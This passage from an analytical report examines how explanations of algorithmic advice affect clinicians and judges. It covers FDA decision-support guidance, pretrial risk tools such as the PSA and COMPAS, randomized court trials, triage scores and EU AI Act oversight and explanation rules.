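The fourth criterion effectively requires explanations. According to CITI Program, clinicians should be able to learn what data the developers used, whether those data represent the intended patients, how the software performed in clinical validation and what its known limitations are. The output should also flag missing or odd inputs and identify the patient-specific factors behind it. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* adds that the FDA wants plain language and enough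 detail without information overload. This list is closer to what doctors need than a heatmap is, because most of it concerns how reliable the system is and for whom.

Lawyers disagree about how the 2026 revision treats automation bias and urgency. In the 2022 version, the FDA discussed both under the third criterion, and software for time-critical decisions automatically failed that criterion. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the FDA has removed this discussion, which would let more software escape regulation. But Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* says the FDA moved it to the fourth criterion. The National Law Review gives the most precise account, saying that the FDA deleted most of the old wording, left some in at least one place, perhaps by oversight, and added new wording under the fourth criterion. The FDA will now consider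 how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is.

The move makes sense, because a doctor with two minutes may be unable to review reasons that she could assess in twenty. But it may change little in practice for urgent software. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* advises that software for time-critical decisions is still a regulated device, and notes that the FDA warns of overreliance, especially when time is short. In *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), Covington likewise sees no fundamental deregulatory shift. An alarm that predicts shock from a monitor's signals would probably remain a device under any of these readings.

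The FDA has relaxed its position on software that gives a single recommendation. It doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met, but it hasn't explained how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate. The radiology experiment gives this position some support, since a ranked list misled doctors more often than a single diagnosis did. But if the software is wrong that only one option is appropriate, the clinician sees no alternative.

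Software that reads scans and X-rays like those in the experiments above would fail the first criterion, so it remains regulated however good its explanations are. The exclusion matters more for tools that work from written records. The developer of such a tool can avoid the FDA's scrutiny by arguing that clinicians are able to review the basis for its advice, without showing that clinicians who review it catch the tool's mistakes. A study using Jabbour and colleagues' design would test whether they do by giving clinicians some wrong recommendations, showing the basis to half of the clinicians, and counting how many wrong recommendations each group follows.

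## Evidence from bail and sentencing decisions

Researchers have tested one risk assessment instrument, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), in real courts by randomly choosing the cases in which judges received a score. Its rules are public and simple enough to apply by hand, unlike those of most of the AI systems in the medical experiments. If people misuse AI advice mainly because they can't see how the AI works, judges should use the PSA well.

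### From a court record to a recommendation

The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) describes the PSA formula, which uses nine facts about a defendant: age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was already pending, and six facts about earlier convictions, jail sentences and missed court dates. The formula assigns points to these facts to score the risk of three outcomes: missing court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence. It doesn't use race, ethnicity or geography.

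Suppose the 23-year-old charged with burglary has one earlier conviction, a misdemeanour for which he served no time. He would score as follows.

| His record | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Has an earlier conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Missed one court date in the last two years | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 4 of 7 | 5 of 13 | 2 of 7 |
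| What the judge sees | 4 on a scale of 1 to 6 | 4 on a scale of 1 to 6 | No flag |

At 22, he would have had two more points toward his new-arrest score, which would have been 5. Once his missed court date is more than two years old, his new-arrest score will drop to 3, but his score for missing court will stay at 4 because totals of 3 and 4 points both convert to 4.

These scores are predictions, and each jurisdiction writes its own framework for combining them with the charge and local policy to produce a recommendation. For example, Davis County's framework, published by Utah Courts, ties supervision to the scores and allows stricter conditions for violent offences. Two counties could therefore make different recommendations about the same man with the same scores.

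Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) tells courts to report all nine facts and to keep the three scores separate. Defendants get much less information from COMPAS, a tool that the company Equivant sells. *Pretrial Assessments*, from NAPSA, an American association of pretrial agencies, quotes researchers who complained that Equivant won't share the tool's factors, weights or detailed validations. However, COMPAS may be simple enough for Equivant to explain by publishing its formula. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, reports that attempts to reconstruct the tool point to a roughly additive formula.

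In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether judges could use COMPAS risk scores at sentencing. Eric Loomis had received a six-year prison sentence from a judge who had seen his high scores. He argued that he couldn't challenge them without knowing how the company calculated them. The court upheld the sentence, partly because he could check the answers and public records used to calculate the scores, and partly because the scores had not determined the sentence. It required future reports containing the scores to warn judges about the tool's limits, including its secret formula. The warning is accurate but doesn't enable a judge to tell whether a particular score is too high.

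### How judges decide without a score

Judges say they consider many things when they set bail, including the charges and the defendant's history, job and local ties. In 2001, Dhami and Ayton tested this with experimental bail cases. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a rule with only two factors best fit the decisions of 75.5% of the participants. The rule was non-compensatory, meaning that once one factor had decided the matter, no other factor could outweigh it. For instance, a magistrate might refuse bail whenever the prosecutor opposes it, even if the defendant has a steady job. Dhami later found the same pattern in records from two British courts.

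A rule can predict a judge's decision without being the reason for it. A prosecutor who opposes bail has usually read the file, so a judge who weighed all the information in it might often reach the same decision as one who only followed the prosecutor.

Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, looked for simple rules in 22,361 cases before 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. They fitted a decision tree to each magistrate's decisions, using at most five questions per decision. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the tree matched at least 85% of decisions.

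But the researchers had first removed about 18% of the cases, those that none of a magistrate's best-fitting trees could predict. For one magistrate, the best tree matched 66% of decisions before this step, and a tree fitted afterwards by another method matched 92%. The study is therefore weaker evidence that judges follow rules than the headline figures suggest. Five questions also allow a much more complicated rule than Dhami and Ayton's two factors.

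The researchers read the records of 100 of the removed cases and found form errors, offences in other counties, and details missing from the database, such as how violent an assault had been. Manchanda and colleagues treat all of this as noise, which is reasonable when fitting a decision tree. But a magistrate who considers how badly a victim was hurt is using relevant evidence that no score based on court records would contain.

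The researchers also found that individual magistrates treated similar cases alike about 76% of the time, while two different magistrates agreed on similar cases only about 55% of the time. The 55% figure is hard to interpret because it is lower than chance would produce. Magistrates refused a personal bond, which lets a defendant out without paying first, in 82.5% of cases, and two people who refused it at random at that rate would agree 71% of the time. The lower agreement may reflect large differences in leniency or the way the researchers sampled the cases.

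If judges rely on a few facts, giving them more facts may not help. They may gain more from learning where their own rule goes wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg and others, which found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk nearly as often as those with a 48% risk. The judges were too lenient with high-risk defendants facing minor charges and too strict with low-risk defendants facing serious ones. A model trained to copy the judges' decisions outperformed the judges, just as Goldberg's models of clinicians had outperformed the clinicians.

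### What a score changes

Risk scores have had modest effects in the laboratory. In a study by Grgić-Hlača and others, participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In a 2019 experiment, Green and Chen found that people who saw a risk score predicted defendants' behaviour more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the score alone. Seeing the score reduced false alarms about both black and white defendants, but its effects differed by race among high-risk defendants.

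Lee and colleagues also cite evidence from Green and Chen that risk scores can change how much weight people give to risk compared with other considerations, even when people's predictions improve. A judge who predicts risk more accurately could therefore make worse decisions if a prominent score led her to give too little weight to the defendant's liberty.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses interim data from a field trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where one judge saw the PSA in about half of 1,891 cases. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 9,855 first arrests from a field trial in four Utah counties, where judges made their first decision from paper files, without a hearing.

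| | Dane County, PSA hidden | Dane County, PSA shown | Utah, PSA hidden | Utah, PSA shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% | 81.7% | 76.4% |

A judge can agree with a recommendation without relying on it. The Dane County judge's decisions matched most of the recommendations even when the judge had not seen them, and showing the judge the recommendations eliminated less than a fifth of the disagreements. In Utah, among people whom the PSA system recommended releasing without cash bail, judges required it from 80% when they did not see the recommendation and 72% when they did.

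It is harder to tell whether the decisions improved, because nobody knows how defendants who had to post bail would have behaved if released without it. Randomization helps with this problem. Suppose a judge who doesn't have the PSA releases 750 of 1,000 defendants without bail, and 600 of them return to court. With the PSA, the judge releases 740 of another 1,000 without bail, and 595 return. Let *G* be the number in each group who would return if released without bail. Randomization makes *G* about the same in both groups.

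| | PSA hidden | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Released, but missed court | 150 | 145 |
| Had to post bail unnecessarily | *G* − 600 | *G* − 595 |
| Total mistakes | *G* − 450 | *G* − 450 |

In the Dane County data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA did not significantly change the judge's rate of mistakes. Following every recommendation would have been worse, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it. That is partly the fault of the local framework, which sets how much risk leads to bail, rather than of the scores.

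One judge is a small sample, however, and may have been unusually good. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, raise another problem. A judge who sees a score in only half of the cases may ignore it to treat everyone consistently, or may learn its patterns and apply them in the other half. In either case, the trial would understate the tool's effect in a court that uses it every day.

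Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003 so that fewer low-risk people would go to prison. Stevenson and Doleac found that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. But judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores and used the scores less over time, and the expected gains in public safety did not appear.

Leniency towards young defendants may be reasonable. Youth raises the chance of reoffending, but many people also think it reduces blame, and a sentencing judge has to consider both. Stevenson and Doleac also found that judges' departures from the recommendations led to longer sentences for black defendants. That looks like bias, although the pattern alone doesn't establish the judges' motive.

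Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 bail judges and found that some made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that these judges were significantly less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, a weak predictor of misconduct. The sample is small, but the results suggest that information outside the score can lead to both good and bad overrides.

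### Why judges depart from open rules

The PSA report lists the nine facts and the events in the defendant's history that produced them. Judges in these trials still often disagreed with its recommendations, so secrecy can't be the only reason judges disagree with an algorithm. Openness may still help, but neither trial tested this by comparing the PSA with a secret version of itself, or the scores with and without the list of facts. Busy judges also may not have read the published formula.

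Some judges also disagreed because they wanted to take less risk than the local framework allowed, or because they knew something about the case that the score left out. Explaining how the points add up would not have changed their minds, and perhaps should not have. It is more useful to tell judges what the score predicts, what it leaves out, how large the risk is, and how their decision would affect it.

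According to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, judges usually know facts that the PSA leaves out, including the strength of the evidence and the defendant's family, job, housing and health. Utah Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018) specifies that the score uses only adult criminal history. A judge who knows what the score covers can consider the missing facts without counting a missed court date twice. She also needs to know which of the missing facts predict anything, or she may give weight to one that doesn't, such as an out-of-state address.

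The predicted outcome may not be the one a judge is worried about. In the Utah trial, "new criminal activity" meant an arrest or citation for any offence that could lead to jail. A judge who hears "high risk of new criminal activity" may imagine an assault, when the most likely event is something minor. Arrests also depend on where the police patrol. Missed court dates are easier to measure, but they include both forgetting a hearing and fleeing, which are different problems.

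A score of 4 doesn't show how likely the outcome is. Stanford Law School (2019) notes that Kentucky's version of the PSA uses labels such as "low", "moderate" and "high", which are no more precise. A Fresno County leaflet does better by pairing a score of 1 for missing court with an 89% success rate and a score of 2 for new arrests with 85%. Without these rates, a judge could easily suppose that a low score means almost no risk. She needs the actual rate among similar people, as with the flagged defendants in the earlier bail example.

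Even the right rate would leave a judge uncertain about the defendant in front of her. A review of six pretrial instruments found that they scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a measure of how well they rank people by risk. Given one defendant who went on to offend or miss court and one who did not, an instrument scoring 0.73 would rate the first as riskier about 73% of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that few studies test whether predicted probabilities match actual outcomes, which means many courts may have no reliable rates to show.

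### What detention or bail would change

Suppose two defendants each have a 40% chance of being arrested again if the judge releases them without bail. Both would get the same risk score, even though cash bail would lower the first defendant's chance to 10% and leave the second's at 40%.

Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores", which take account of what would happen under each decision. With two possible decisions, there are four kinds of defendant.

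| | Not arrested if given cash bail | Arrested if given cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Not arrested if released without it | Safe | Backlash |
| Arrested if released without it | Preventable | Hopeless |

Bail prevents an arrest only in the "preventable" group. In the "backlash" group it causes one, perhaps because a man who can't pay loses his job while he is in jail. Let *p*₀ be the chance of arrest without bail and *p*₁ the chance with it. If an arrest costs 1 and imposing bail costs *c*, bail is worth imposing when

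*p*₀ − *p*₁ > *c*

A risk score supplies only *p*₀, so a judge who relies on it in effect treats *p*₁ as zero. If *c* is 0.2, she would impose bail on both men, since their 40% risk is above 20%. But bail lowers the first man's risk by 30 points and doesn't change the second man's, so only the first should have to pay. Imai and colleagues also allow for regret, an extra loss when a judge imposes bail on someone who would have been fine without it.

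Applying the framework to the Utah trial showed that whether the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) improved judges' decisions depended on how harmful one considers cash bail. Judges were harsher without the PSA, so decisions made with it look better to people who consider cash bail more harmful. People who disagree about whether the PSA works may therefore be disagreeing about how bad it is to jail someone unnecessarily.

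A court could not yet use the proposal. Imai and colleagues developed a way to evaluate decisions, not a score for judges. Nobody can observe what the same person would do under two different decisions, so any estimate of *p*₁ for a particular defendant rests on assumptions about other people. In Utah, the researchers had to assume they had measured everything relevant that the judges saw, including the text of police affidavits. This was plausible because the judges worked from files, but it would be much less plausible in a court where judges meet defendants.

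A judge could still use simpler information, such as the measured effects of reminders, supervision and bail. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Promoting Success* recommends court-date notifications and states that financial conditions have not proved effective. A text message might do more than bail for a defendant who is likely to forget his hearing. Researchers could test whether this information helps by giving it to some judges alongside the risk score and giving others the score alone.

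### What the defendant needs

The judge needs information to help her make a decision. The defendant and his lawyer need different information so they can challenge the facts, the rules and the judge's reasons.

Lawyers can check the facts behind a risk score if the report lists them, as the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) report does. A lawyer who finds a juvenile conviction among the nine facts can have it removed, because the PSA's rules exclude juvenile convictions. Manchanda and colleagues found another kind of recording error, a court form on which someone had ticked two incompatible kinds of bail.

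To challenge the rules, the lawyer needs the formula and the local framework. She might accept that her client missed court but argue that the two-year limit is arbitrary, or that the county recommends bail at too low a score. Loomis could check his answers but could not make this kind of argument. A list of attributions would not have let him make it either, because it leaves out the rule.

The judge's own reasons may matter most. Judges required cash bail from most Utah defendants whom the PSA system would have released without it, so even a perfect explanation of the PSA would not have told those defendants why they had to post bail. The Harris County forms have a space for the reasons and evidence behind each decision, which a lawyer can then dispute.

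She also needs a chance to use this information. In the Utah trial, neither the defendant nor a lawyer could say anything before the first decision. An error in the file could therefore keep someone in jail until a later hearing, even if the report showed it clearly.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act deals with these two sets of needs in separate articles. Article 14 concerns the people who oversee a high-risk system. The developer must design the system so that these people can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and remain aware of automation bias.

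Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it, since people can know that a system makes mistakes and still miss them. Article 14 of the EU AI Act singles out overreliance, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign of it in the evidence from courts, where judges often override the tools. Judges in European courts may behave differently, because most of this evidence is American and concerns simple scores. A fluent written recommendation might be harder for a judge to resist than a score of 4 out of 6.

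Article 86 gives a right to an explanation of the decision as well as the software, which is closer to what a defence lawyer needs than an explanation of the score alone. It doesn't expressly require the court to disclose the formula.

Under the 2026 amendments, Article 14 will apply to tools for criminal courts from 2 December 2027. Article 86 appears to have applied since August 2026, though its effect before December 2027 is unclear. It is also debatable whether a fixed table of points like the PSA counts as an AI system under the Act.

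Article 86 covers only decisions based on the system's output. If a judge sees a recommendation to release a man and jails him anyway, she could say she did not base her decision on the recommendation. He would then have to rely on ordinary criminal procedure to find out why she jailed him.
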